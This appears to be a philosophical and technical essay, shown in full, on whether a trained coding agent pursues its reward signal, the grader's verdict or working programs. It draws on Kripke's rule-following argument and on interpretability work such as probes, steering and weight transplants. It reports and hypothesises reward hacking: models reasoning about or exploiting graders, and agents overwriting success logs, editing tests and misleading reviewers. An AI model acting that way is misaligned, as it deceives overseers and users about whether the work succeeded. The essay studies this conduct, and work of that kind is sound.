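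Suppose X becomes active when at least two of three sources support a draft: the test results, a comparison with the problem statement, and examples the agent has worked out for itself. When a test is mistaken, only the test results support the program that returns the last occurrence, so X stays inactive. X could stand for "this program works" or for "at least two of these three sources support the draft", and the agent's behaviour so far fits both.

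Giving the agent a new clue would reveal the difference. A language model can often use information from its prompt without changing its weights. Suppose the prompt explains that a customer's simulator freezes whenever a program is broken. If a report of freezing then makes X inactive, X now responds to a fourth clue, and a fixed list of three no longer describes it.

Whether an agent can judge the outcome without relying on the verdict depends largely on what it could observe in training. An agent that writes each program without seeing any tests has only the problem statement and the code to go on, so it can predict a pass only by judging whether the program works. An agent that can run the grader's own tests before submitting needs no other source of information, and training gives it no reason to develop one. It may then be able to judge whether the program works only by predicting the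 verdict. An agent that knows graders well might even have several ways to predict the verdict, using the test file, the grader's past comments or the instructions given to a human reviewer.

Dretske's proposal rules out nearby clues that lie between the state and the distant condition, but it doesn't rule out later consequences of that condition. The bacteria example doesn't show this gap. For an agent that doesn't see the tests, passing them is a later consequence of the program's working. In training, every route by which the agent learns that the program works also lets it learn that the program will pass. New routes would exclude "the code looks tidy" as the content of X, but they wouldn't exclude "this will pass" unless some of them carried information about whether the program works and none about whether it will pass.

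Philosophers also dispute whether learning solves even the original problem. The proposal would imply that innate perceptual systems can't misrepresent anything, and Dretske later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement.

### A language with a hundred sentences

The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies asked the related question of whether a speaker can be using one theory of grammar and not another when both fit everything the speaker says.

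Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, and therefore a hundred sentences. One theory of the language has a hundred rules, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has 21 rules, one for each name and each predicate and one for combining them. The two theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so anyone who understands the language conforms to both.

Evans held that the speaker could still tacitly know just one of the two theories. If it is the theory with 21 rules, the same state is involved whenever the speaker understands any of the ten sentences containing a given name. Someone who had learned the name and a predicate from other sentences would then understand a sentence combining them on first hearing, and someone who forgot what the name meant would no longer understand any of the ten. If the speaker instead relied on a hundred separate rules, they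 would have to learn each sentence separately and could forget one without losing the others.

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies Davies's later version of this idea to language models. Davies requires a common causal factor, a mechanism involved in every case a rule covers. If a model uses one stored fact to answer every question about where the Eiffel Tower is, changing that fact will change all the answers, but if it has memorised each answer separately, changing one will not affect the others.

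Davies thought neural networks couldn't meet his conditions for tacit knowledge, because they represent the same word slightly differently in different contexts. Budding replies that it is enough for similar inputs to have similar representations. In one experiment that Budding discusses, editing a model's stored fact about a landmark also changed its answers to reworded questions. Budding considers this preliminary evidence that some models have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.

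### Damaging the coding agent

The same test could show whether the coding agent chooses drafts based on the verdict or the outcome. Suppose the agent can predict whether a draft will pass, recognise whether a draft does what the problem asks, and choose which draft to submit. These three abilities always agree in episodes where the verdict and the outcome coincide. A researcher could disable one part of the network at a time and see which abilities fail together.

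If the agent can no longer predict passes and starts submitting bad drafts, but still recognises correct programs, its choices probably depend on the verdict. If it can no longer recognise correct programs and starts submitting bad drafts, but still predicts passes, its choices probably depend on the outcome. If all three abilities always fail together, the agent may have a single state for success rather than separate states for the verdict and the outcome.

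The table shows how much this could reveal in the three-weight model. It gives the probability that the agent writes the working program in an ordinary training episode after a researcher sets one of the three predictions to zero.

| Agent | Undamaged | No signal prediction | No verdict prediction | No outcome prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First start (1.7, 1.4, 1.9) | 99.3% | 96.4% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
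| Second start (1.0, 1.1, 2.9) | 99.3% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 89.1% |

The damage shows that the second agent relies much more on the outcome, a difference that can't be seen in the identical training records. The log-odds fall by exactly the missing weight, so the researcher could recover all three weights without ever showing the agent a flawed grader or an open log. An agent with one combined prediction would fall to 50% when it lost that prediction.

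This calculation assumes that the researcher knows which prediction is which. In a real network, the damage would show only that there are several components and how heavily the agent's choices depend on each. If two components respond identically on every coinciding episode, those episodes can't show which one is about the verdict.

When an internal state's causes always occur together, its connections to the model's other abilities might still show what it stands for. In the text that a language model learns from before reinforcement learning, passing tests and working properly are often different things. Suppose reinforcement learning has linked the agent's submissions to a state formed in that earlier training, and that this state is also active when the model explains how test suites work, but not when it explains what a program is for. That would be a good reason to label it as a state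 about tests, even though the reward never distinguished tests from outcomes. Experiments would have to establish whether researchers can find such states with probes and change behaviour by steering them. A small network trained from scratch on episodes in which the causes coincide would have no earlier uses on which to base a label.

### Whether this structure is only another disposition

A supporter of the dispositional account could object that losing abilities together is itself a disposition. Saying that two abilities share a mechanism would then mean only that certain damage to the network would remove both, and the representational account would add nothing.

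Evans described tacit knowledge as a disposition in what he called a full-blooded sense, where ascribing a disposition means claiming that a single state causally explains all the behaviour in question. The pattern of abilities lost after damage is evidence for such a state, but it can mislead. A network with a spare copy of a component might keep an ability after the original is destroyed, and imprecise damage might disrupt two unrelated components that happen to share some weights. The evidence could mislead in these ways only if the causal structure is something more than the results of the damage.

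The objection is stronger against the claim that the structure matters to the target. A complete list of what a frozen network would do on every input would already include every log it would overwrite, so knowing the mechanism would add nothing to the list. But nobody could ever compile that list, and the mechanism may be the best available guide to what the network would do on untried inputs.

However, we couldn't tell from the list how further training would change the agent. Suppose the one-step and two-step agents both learn to recognise mistaken tests. In the two-step agent, this could weaken the link between a pass and the state that triggers submission, and everything else that relies on this state, such as the agent's reports to users, would also change. The one-step agent has no such link, so it might keep submitting broken programs that pass until training corrected that behaviour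 separately.

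## What has been found inside trained networks

Damaging part of a network shows how much the network's choices depend on that part, but a researcher also has to find the part and have a reason to label it "verdict" rather than "outcome". Researchers have begun looking for such parts in real models, partly because a model's written reasoning doesn't fully show what drives its behavior. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two checkpoints of o3 reasoned in writing about their grader in 30–32% of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

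### Probes, steering and transplants

As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read one fact from such a list, h:

score = a · h + b

Researchers collect activations from many inputs and label each input by whether the fact they care about is true of it, such as whether a draft works. They then adjust the probe's parameters, a and b, until inputs with one label score high and inputs with the other score low. If the probe also does well on new inputs, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form.

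A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. Suppose an agent in the three-weight model has weights of 2.5 on the signal, 2.5 on the verdict and 0 on the outcome. A probe for the outcome would be right every time because the agent predicts the outcome correctly, even though the agent doesn't use that prediction.

A probe fitted only to episodes in which the candidate targets coincide can't tell them apart. If one researcher labels drafts by whether they work and another labels the same drafts by whether they pass, every draft gets the same label from both. The same fitting procedure then gives both researchers the same a and b, and therefore the same probe. To tell the candidates apart, they need labels from another source, such as cases in which the candidates diverge, or sentences that describe one candidate without the others.

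Anthropic's researchers run a model on two sentences that differ only in the idea of interest, such as one saying that the assistant is writing code and the same one with "and will be graded" added. Subtracting one list of activations from the other gives a direction, v, that should correspond to the idea. They can use v as a probe by measuring how closely the model's activations on other text align with it.

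Activation steering uses the same direction to intervene. While the model is running, the researchers replace h with

h′ = h + c v

where a positive c strengthens the idea and a negative c suppresses it. If the model then behaves differently, something along v affects what it does. The weights stay as they were, so steering avoids one difficulty with the contrastive belief experiments, which had to fine-tune the model. But it can push the activations to values that no actual input would produce.

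Weight transplanting does change the network. Researchers train a copy of it on a different goal and move a small share of the copy's weights into the original. If the original then pursues the new goal, those weights were enough to redirect it, but this doesn't show what it was pursuing before. The first agent in the three-weight model overwrites the log 17% of the time when the script has crashed. If it receives a signal weight of 5 from a copy retrained to tamper with logs, it overwrites the log 85% of the time.

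### A maze network and a Craftax agent

In an early attempt to find a goal inside a network, Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied one that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner region, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" usually favoured the same moves. They reported in 2023 that the trained network pursued more than one goal, depending on the context. They found eleven channels, or groups of activations, that tracked the cheese's location. By editing these channels, they could partly control where the network went and send it towards places that had no cheese.

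The editing provides much stronger evidence than a probe would have, because it shows that the network's representation of the cheese's position influenced the route. The network also tended to head towards the corner, so it had more than one target. However, the cheese's position varied within the corner region during training, so the two goals didn't coincide perfectly, and learning to track the cheese was useful. Both goals are also places in the maze, so the experiment distinguishes between two possible outcomes but doesn't show whether the reward signal was itself a target.

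A later, preliminary study looked for goals in an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The game rewards the agent for achievements in gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. The agent had about 5 million weights and trained for a billion steps. The researcher fitted linear probes to its activations to predict which of several goals and subgoals it might be pursuing, and fitted baseline probes to the raw description of the game the agent received as input.

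Both sets of probes were accurate, but the ones that read the agent's activations did no better than the baseline. What the agent should do next is often obvious from its surroundings and inventory, so a probe can predict its apparent goal even if the agent doesn't represent one. The researcher concluded that the agent doesn't represent explicit goals. That goes a little further than the comparison allows, since the baseline was already so accurate that even probes reading a real goal representation could hardly have beaten it. The failed intervention is better evidence, because steering along the directions the probes had found did not make the agent pursue other goals.

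The researcher trained copies of the agent on narrower rewards, such as one only for killing cows, and transplanted small sets of their weights into the original. Between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, were enough for the original to do as well as the copy on the new task.

The researcher found a different set of weights for each new goal, and no general place where the agent stores its goal. The transplants probably strengthened immediate reactions, such as approaching a nearby cow, without changing any long-range plan. If so, the agent resembles the patchwork of narrow motivations that Mallen and Shlegeris describe. Such an agent may choose its actions without representing any target, so there may be no good answer to the question of which target it represents. The goals in this study were all things to do in the game, so the study doesn't show whether an agent's target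 is the signal, the verdict, or what the designers wanted.

### Signs of a grader in Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 4.8 reports two kinds of evidence that the model thought about graders during training.

Written reasoning is the more direct kind of evidence. Early snapshots of the model sometimes wondered what a grader would check, even when nothing in the task mentioned one. In one episode, a user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model guessed that the grader's computer might be set to an earlier date and reasoned about how to satisfy the grader, rather than asking the user what to do. At least by the model's own account, satisfying the grader differed from giving the user what they wanted, and the model focused on the grader. Anthropic took such cases to imply that the model, at that stage, prioritized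 appearing to succeed over succeeding. The company saw no clear instances of this in the final model, which also made fewer misleading claims about its work than earlier models did.

Anthropic also looked for thoughts about graders that the model never wrote down. The researchers used a natural language autoencoder, part of which turns a list of activations into a short description in English. They sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and picked fifty random tokens from the model's output in each. They translated the activations at those tokens and had a Claude model judge whether each description was about a grader or a marking scheme. They also checked whether the model was adapting its behaviour to game the grader, which Anthropic calls exploitative awareness.

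In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions mentioned a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's written output did. Exploitative awareness appeared in 0.5% of all episodes, including some whose prompts mentioned grading, where it may be fairly harmless. Anthropic doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. It thinks the 5% could be too low because the method looked at so few tokens. If a model thought about its grader on 1% of the tokens in an episode, a random sample of fifty tokens would miss those thoughts about 60% of the time.

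The same arithmetic can also make the figure too high. Suppose one flagged token is enough to count an episode, and the translator and judge wrongly flag one token in a thousand. Then 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%, of episodes would count as grader-aware even if the model never thought about a grader. Anthropic says other early experiments give it some confidence that the descriptions aren't simply invented, but a figure of 5% depends heavily on the error rate, which nobody has published.

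Even if the 5% figure were accurate, it would show only that the model sometimes represents a grader. A model whose goal is to write working programs may well also represent that someone will check them. The 0.5% figure is closer to measuring the model's goal, but it comes from using one model to assess descriptions of another model's activations, and no one intervened on those activations to test whether the behaviour depended on them.

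### Steering a model away from its grader

Anthropic did include interventions in a fuller study, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two releases of a model with the same weights. It ran the study on another version of the model and warns that results for the final version could differ significantly.

The researchers divided the coding tasks used in training into high and low risk of "grader hacking", in which the model exploits a language-model grader. They again translated activations at fifty tokens per episode. Grader awareness was more common in the high-risk tasks, and exploitative awareness occurred almost exclusively there. Anthropic gives the rates in charts. A summary by Digital Applied (2026) reports rates of roughly 24% for grader awareness and 6% for exploitative awareness in high-risk tasks, but the card's text doesn't confirm those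 numbers.

Probes made from pairs of prompts gave similar results. Some of the prompts said that the assistant's code would be graded for correctness or style, and others said that the assistant was exploiting a language model acting as judge. Activations from the high-risk tasks pointed more strongly in the probes' directions than activations from the low-risk tasks. Within the high-risk tasks, activations from episodes that the translation method had already flagged also pointed more strongly in these directions than activations from unflagged episodes. Because the probes don't depend on the translator, these results make it less likely that the translator invented the grader.

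Awareness also increased during training, mostly in the high-risk tasks. This would be expected if training strengthens a model's attention to its grader when pleasing the grader can differ from doing good work. It would suggest that a network trained only on episodes where the two coincide is less likely to develop such attention. But the high-risk tasks also reward behaviour that another model judges, and the low-risk tasks may have had no such judge for the model to consider.

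To test whether the awareness affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed it in a random sample of the high-risk tasks. They made three steering directions from pairs of prompts, one about being graded and two about exploiting a judge, and a control direction from a pair of sentences about a train arriving at or leaving a station. They kept the steering weak enough to have a negligible effect on the quality of the output. Then they counted three habits in the way the model presented its code:

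- flagging minor decisions as judgement calls
- drawing attention to its own good conduct
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions.

Suppressing grader awareness made these habits rarer and lowered the model's reward for its behaviour. The prompt pair aimed most specifically at exploiting a judge lowered the reward most. Anthropic believes that graders encouraged these habits, which it doesn't consider obviously desirable. So the grader's preference seems to have differed from the designers' wishes, and weakening the model's representation of the grader moved its behaviour away from what the grader preferred. This is the best evidence in either card that a representation of the grader drives behaviour that the intended outcome wouldn't explain.

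This finding covers only a small part of what the model did. The researchers didn't measure other effects, but they observed that the steering mainly changed how the model presented its solutions and had less influence on their content or on its approach to the problem. A network need not use the same candidate target for every decision, and this model may have used its idea of the grader to decide how to describe a program and something else to decide how to write it.

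Some feature of the training prompts must also have encouraged the habits, in addition to the model's awareness of the grader. The model showed little of this awareness in transcripts of Anthropic staff using it for coding. But when the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the habits and the reward fell while the awareness fell only modestly.

### Telling the grader from the signal

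The drop in reward doesn't show whether the agent was pursuing the grader's approval or the reward signal used in training, because an agent pursuing either would earn less if steering made it worse at pleasing the grader. The prompts behind the steering directions don't separate the two either. They mention training, grading and judges together, and none describes a verdict that differs from the recorded score.

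Better prompts would help only if the network keeps the two ideas far enough apart. Take the agent whose weights are 3.1 on the signal, 0 on the verdict and 1.9 on the outcome, and suppose it stores each prediction along its own direction of length 1. If the signal's and verdict's directions were at right angles, removing everything along the verdict's direction wouldn't affect the agent at all. Now suppose these two directions overlap, with a cosine of 0.8, while the outcome's direction stays at right angles to the verdict's. Removing the verdict's direction then takes away 80% of the signal prediction in an ordinary training episode. The log-odds of writing the working program become

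3.1 × 0.2 + 1.9 = 2.52

and the agent writes the working program 92.6% of the time instead of 99.3%. A researcher could easily conclude that it cares about the verdict, to which it gives no weight. The agent with 3.1 on the verdict and 0 on the signal would fall further, to 87%, but one would have to know how much the directions overlap to interpret the difference.

A more informative experiment on a real coding agent would start with sentences in which the candidate targets differ, such as one about a reviewer rejecting a program logged as a success and another about a reviewer approving a program logged as a failure. The researchers would check how similar the resulting directions are, suppress each one separately, and do the same with a direction for whether the program works. They could then interpret the effects as they would the effects of damaging the agent.

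Neither of Anthropic's studies included this comparison. The model in the steering study, like the o3 checkpoints, probably didn't train only on episodes where the candidate targets coincide, since it could earn reward in the high-risk tasks by exploiting the judge.

### How far to trust the readings

Anthropic warns that natural language autoencoders can hallucinate. Their descriptions alone show that the model associates its situation with an idea, but not that it is reasoning about the idea or acting on it. During one long programming session, the autoencoder repeatedly described the model as tired, though the model never said it was. Taking that description literally would be rash, and the same caution applies when the tool produces a description about satisfying a grader.

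Anthropic used probes, translated activations and direct follow-up questions to measure whether the model suspected it was being tested, and the results were only weakly correlated. The methods may have picked up different aspects of the same suspicion, or some may have measured it badly. The agreement between probes and translations about graders is encouraging, but it concerns averages over groups of episodes. Agreement about what one model was doing at one moment is harder to achieve.

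Failing to find a representation is even weaker evidence. Anthropic also looked for grader awareness with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of simpler features, and couldn't measure it that way. Its researchers suspect that the set lacked the right features or that their way of interpreting features was inadequate. If they had used only this method, they might have concluded that the model had no representation of a grader.

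Steering results can also mislead. In the Opus 4.8 tests, Anthropic suppressed directions related to being evaluated, and the model misbehaved more. But suppressing unrelated directions, such as the one from the sentences about a train, also increased misbehaviour, though by less, and the steering was strong enough to make the model's output worse in general. An effect is evidence about a particular idea only to the extent that it exceeds the effect of steering along an arbitrary direction.

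Reports on newer models don't always include an intervention. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator model examines the activations, and a judge then scores how far awareness of being tested shaped a real choice. The commentator cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, the level at which the judge connects the awareness to something the model did. The commentator's objection is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The same objection would apply to a high score for thinking about graders.

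Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full understanding of how neural networks produce their behaviour, but now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey considers monitoring of activations more urgent because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

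A monitor can be useful if it catches bad behaviour more often than chance and doesn't raise too many false alarms. Showing this takes less evidence than establishing which candidate target an agent pursues.

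## The rule-following argument applied to a trained network

Interpretability research can reveal an agent's target only if there is a fact about what the target is. The best-known argument that there may be no such fact comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Kripke presents the argument as it struck him when he read Wittgenstein. He does not endorse it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out.

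### Plus and quus

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic replies that, given what you have always meant by "plus", the right answer is 5. Perhaps you have always meant quus, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* defines as follows:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

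Every sum you have ever done fits both rules. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about you must make it false.

You might reply that you learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together. The sceptic then asks what makes it true that by "count" you meant count and not "quount", a rule that agrees with counting on every heap you have met. The same question arises for any further instruction that explains the last one. Kripke also argues that neither mental images, nor distinctive feelings, nor the greater simplicity of addition makes it true that you meant plus.

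The sceptic allows you a perfect memory and access to every fact about your mind and behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that if you still couldn't find the fact that makes plus the rule you follow, that would be because no such fact exists. On the usual reading, then, the argument is about what following a rule consists in, not how anyone could know which rule a person follows. It extends to intentions and desires, because an action can fulfil a desire or fail to, much as an answer can fit a rule or fail to.

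### A target with a switch in it

We can make a similar puzzle for the coding agent. A spliced target for the agent would be a working program in every episode until training ends, and a 1 in the log in every episode after that. The agent's whole training record fits this target.

The record also fits the signal, the verdict and the intended outcome, but this kind of rival differs from them because further episodes can't eliminate it. If the agent passes up a thousand chances to overwrite the log, the sceptic can say the switch comes at the thousand-and-first.

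An observer who has the frozen network's weights, along with its activations and output probabilities for every possible input, is in the same position as Kripke's person with perfect memory. The sceptic asks what in these numbers makes working programs the target, so that overwriting the log tomorrow would be a failure rather than a success.

One might answer that the end of training doesn't change what the network computes. It gives the same probabilities for the same input before and after, so an agent that always repairs its program when the log is open will keep doing so. This answers a doubt about what the agent will do. Barman and colleagues raise the same kind of doubt when they ask how you know that you have a disposition to add and not to quadd. Developers can check a frozen network's dispositions one input at a time.

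Kripke's sceptic can accept all these predictions and still say that the agent pursues the spliced target and has failed at it in every episode since the switch. The agent's dispositions could rule this out only if they determined which of its actions are mistakes. Kripke argues that they can't, because dispositions are finite, include dispositions to make errors, and don't establish what anyone ought to do.

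### Cases that no disposition covers

Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, calls numbers inaccessible if they are so large that a person would die before taking them in. A function that gives 5 for inaccessible numbers and matches addition on all others also fits everything the person is disposed to say.

Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, replies that finite things can have endlessly many dispositions. A sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in a glass of water in Los Angeles, Bucharest or anywhere else. Yamada takes more seriously the worry that our physical make-up limits which dispositions we can have. Nobody is disposed to add two numbers whose digits would run the length of the Great Wall of China in ten-point type. Yamada accepts that we can't follow the addition rule in such cases, but denies that this stops us from understanding it.

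A frozen network has definite output probabilities for every input it can take, so it lacks dispositions only for inputs that are too long for it. But a program that finds the first occurrence of a number should do so in a list of any length, including lists too long for any computer to store. Perhaps nothing about the agent determines whether it wants programs that work on every list or programs that work on every list of fewer than 10^100 entries.

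If so, the agent's target is indeterminate in that respect, but this has little bearing on whether it pursues the signal or the outcome. Those two targets already favour different actions on some short inputs, such as a message showing that the log is open, and the network has a disposition for each of those inputs.

### What could count as the agent's mistake

Suppose somebody always forgets to carry, so she answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that she means plus and gets the sum wrong. But if her dispositions determine what she means, she seems to mean some other function, for which 28 is the right answer.

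A complete list of the coding agent's dispositions has the same gap, because it doesn't mark any action as a mistake. The first agent in the three-weight model sides with the flawed grader 77% of the time. Those choices are mistakes if its target is the outcome, but if its target is the verdict, the other 23% are the mistakes.

Yamada points out that the relevant disposition need not be a disposition to get things right. On a simple version, someone follows the rule "if C, do A" if they would do A whenever it seemed to them that C. A person whose watch runs fast can then follow the rule of taking a pill every six hours while taking one more often. Yamada considers this version inadequate as it stands, but it shows how a theory based on dispositions can allow for error.

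By the same reasoning, the agent pursues working programs if it would submit whatever seemed to it to work. Submitting a broken program that had fooled it would then be a mistake. But this relies on a fact about how the program seemed to the agent. If the agent has a single internal state for "works" and "will pass", there may be no fact about whether the program seemed to work or seemed like it would pass. This is less of a problem for a language model whose earlier training on text gave it separate states for the two.

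An agent might also be wrong about its own target. Wright (2012) distinguishes which rule someone follows from what that rule requires in a particular case. An agent that wants working programs but misreads the task is mistaken about what its target requires. If an agent writes "I want working programs" and then overwrites the log 80% of the time, it may instead be mistaken about which target it has.

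We usually give some weight to a person's statement of what they intend, since people rarely have to observe themselves to learn this. Crispin Wright has even proposed that a person's best judgement about what they intend determines what they intend. A language model's statement about its aims is one more output, and training may have shaped it separately from the choices the model makes while coding. It would deserve similar weight only if such statements reliably matched what the model did in new situations. If they didn't, developers would have good reason to treat the statement, rather than the behaviour, as the mistake, because they need to predict the model's actions.

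### Whether a target implies an "ought"

If you mean plus by "+", you ought to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, but a disposition is only a fact about what you would answer. Kripke thought that almost all the objections to dispositional accounts of meaning reduce to this one.

This objection is less troubling for targets than for meanings, because nobody thinks that an agent whose target is the signal ought to overwrite the log. In Yamada's view, following a rule requires only a difference between success and failure. Someone who checks the alarm clock every night and forgets once has failed to do what they usually do, but hasn't done anything wrong. Likewise, an agent that pursues the signal and leaves a 0 in the log has failed by its own standard, even if everyone else is pleased. But the agent's dispositions would still have to determine that standard, so the problem of error remains.

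Boghossian also doubts that meaning is normative in the strict sense. He objects instead that what you mean by "+" can't be your disposition to say 125, because the meaning explains the disposition and nothing can explain itself.

The same objection applies to the claim that an agent would overwrite logs, edit tests and mislead reviewers because it pursues a high score. If pursuing a high score only means being disposed to do these things, that pursuit can't explain why the agent has those dispositions. It can still explain a single act, just as a general dislike of risk can explain why someone turned down a particular investment. To explain the whole pattern, we need something that produces it, such as the weights in the three-weight model. This is a point in favour of the representational account.

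### Idealised and composite dispositions

Philosophers who want dispositions to determine meaning have tried to extend those dispositions to cases a person could never reach. Simon Blackburn compares a person to a glass that would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. He suggests that a person could similarly have an extended disposition to give the correct sum of two enormous numbers.

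Boghossian replies that a glass on Alpha Centauri would still have the same physical nature, but a person who could take in such enormous numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. She could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with that brain, but that doesn't show she has the potential to do so now.

Running the coding agent on a new input with the same weights is like moving the glass, while adding weights or retraining the agent to handle longer inputs is like enlarging the brain. So the agent's present dispositions include what it would do with an open log, but not what a larger successor would do.

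*Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo, 2021) sets out Jared Warren's solution in detail. You may die before you finish adding two huge numbers, but you are disposed to add each column of digits correctly. Together, these linked dispositions make up a composite disposition to give the right answer, so the solution doesn't require a larger brain.

An experiment by Barman and colleagues shows one way to look for such steps in a model. They gave the language model Qwen3-32B a rule for adding column by column and asked it to write down every step. On five-digit numbers, it gave the right sum for 90 of 100 problems, but it carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90. Over all the lengths tested, it removed the used digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps but got the new carry right in only 49.4%, about as often as if it had always guessed the same value. Its correct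 sums mostly didn't come from the steps it wrote down, so joining those steps together would give the wrong account of how it adds. Someone could make the same error by piecing together an agent's target from its separate dispositions to notice an open log, estimate the chance of a repair and choose an action.

To allow for mistakes, Warren counts only the answers that a person would give in the great majority of normal situations and would still give after rechecking. Normal situations exclude drunkenness, exhaustion and anything else that interferes with thinking. Guardo asks why these dispositions should determine meaning when people also have dispositions to answer wrongly while drunk. One can't reply that the sober answers are the correct ones, because the theory has to explain what makes an answer correct.

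An analogous theory of targets could exclude damaged weights or badly corrupted text as abnormal without favouring a candidate. It couldn't exclude flawed graders and open logs on the same grounds, because the network doesn't malfunction when it encounters them. Developers who count only the situations in which the agent writes working programs have already assumed that working programs are its target.

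C. B. Martin and John Heil treat a disposition as a real power of an object, not just a matter of what would happen in various conditions. Other things can prevent the power from showing itself. A wire may be live even if a safety device would cut the current as soon as anyone touched it. Similarly, a person may have the power to add any two numbers even though death would interrupt the longest sums. Alexander Bird and Toby Handfield discuss the difficulty of explaining why the power to add should determine what someone means when the disposition to grow old and die is just as real.

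Suppose part of the coding agent's network pushes it towards overwriting the log, and another part always blocks this. The agent never overwrites a log, but it has the power to. This matters because further training could remove the block. But having this power doesn't show that the signal is the agent's target, since we could equally describe the block as part of what the agent pursues and the push as the interference.

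### Natural targets, basic facts and other people

David Lewis proposed that some properties are more natural than others and therefore better candidates for what people mean. Adding is doing the same thing whatever the size of the numbers, while quadding is, in his phrase, "worse by a disjunction". On his view, if a person's use of a word fits both, the word means adding because adding is more natural.

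Defining the spliced target also takes an extra disjunction, so Lewis's proposal counts against it. But the proposal doesn't obviously favour the intended outcome over the signal, because a 1 in a log is at least as simple a target as a program that works on every list. Boghossian questions whether any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions, and comparing a log entry with a working program seems no easier.

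Boghossian concludes that if natural facts alone determine what we mean, then what we mean is indeterminate. The alternative is that facts about meaning are basic, and that even a complete description of someone in other terms would not settle what that person means. Kripke had called this kind of response desperate because it leaves the nature of such facts mysterious.

If targets were basic in this way, two agents with the same weights, history and surroundings could have different targets, and no experiment would reveal the difference. But Boghossian's argument concerns functions that give different values only for inaccessible numbers. Even if it succeeds, natural facts could still determine whether an agent pursues the signal or the outcome, because these two targets differ on inputs that are easy to supply.

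Kripke reads Wittgenstein as solving the problem by giving up the search for a fact about the individual. We are entitled to say that Jones means addition by "plus" if his answers agree with ours often enough, especially in simple cases, and his mistakes aren't bizarre. This practice is useful for telling, for example, which grocers will give us five apples when we ask for five.

On this view, developers may say that the agent wants working programs as long as its choices match what they would expect of an agent that did. During training, the reward signal and working programs coincided, so the developers would have had no occasion to correct the agent for preferring the signal. They are therefore least entitled to say it wants working programs in cases where the two differ, which are the cases that matter most to them. Barman and colleagues add that other people continually hold a speaker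 to a rule, whereas a model is tested only against a fixed record of past judgements. A frozen network can respond to correction within a conversation but doesn't retain it afterwards.

George Wilson instead concludes from Kripke's argument that there are facts about what we mean, but that they are settled only over time. This resembles the view that the first episodes in which an agent's candidate targets diverge help to create its target. Critics object that Wilson's account faces the same sceptical challenge it was meant to avoid. Whether or not they are right, the account would make human meanings as unfinished as the agent's target.

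### Models that stop adding correctly

Another experiment by Barman and colleagues produced results that look like a real case of quus. They trained language models on 50,000 addition problems with numbers up to a fixed length, then tested them on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The last row of the table is for a model that also received labels marking each digit's position.

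| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with position labels | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Two other models, GPT-2 small and OPT-125M, solved only 30% and 36% of problems within the trained length. Their fall to 0% is weaker evidence because they hadn't learned to add even the shorter numbers reliably.

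Barman and colleagues argue that a model that had learned the rule for addition should keep applying it to longer numbers, or at least get worse gradually. They take the models' sudden drop in accuracy on longer numbers as a sign that the models had learned patterns tied to the lengths they trained on.

But a collapse in accuracy doesn't show that a model has switched to another rule. Someone following quus answers 5 on purpose, and 5 is correct by their rule. Evidence of a similar switch in a model would be a pattern in its wrong answers that another function predicts. A score that counts only completely correct answers can't reveal such a pattern. If errors in different digits were independent, a model that got each digit right two-thirds of the time would produce a perfect 17-digit answer only about 0.1% of the time, which is Llama's score on slightly longer numbers. A model that always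 answered 5 would score 0%, so the two failures would get almost the same score.

The position labels give some reason to describe the result as failed addition. They help the model line up the digits but contain no information about how to add or carry, and they raised accuracy on the longest numbers from 0% to 34.2%. So part of the difficulty was probably keeping track of long numbers. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't fully separate this difficulty from difficulty applying the rule. The labelled model is also a different network, so its higher accuracy doesn't prove that the original had learned to add.

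Improving what a model represents wasn't enough alone to make it reliable on the longest sums. In ordinary Llama-3.2-1B, a probe could read the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Training with additional information about numbers raised this to 84.8%, but the model still got only 0.1% of the longest sums right.

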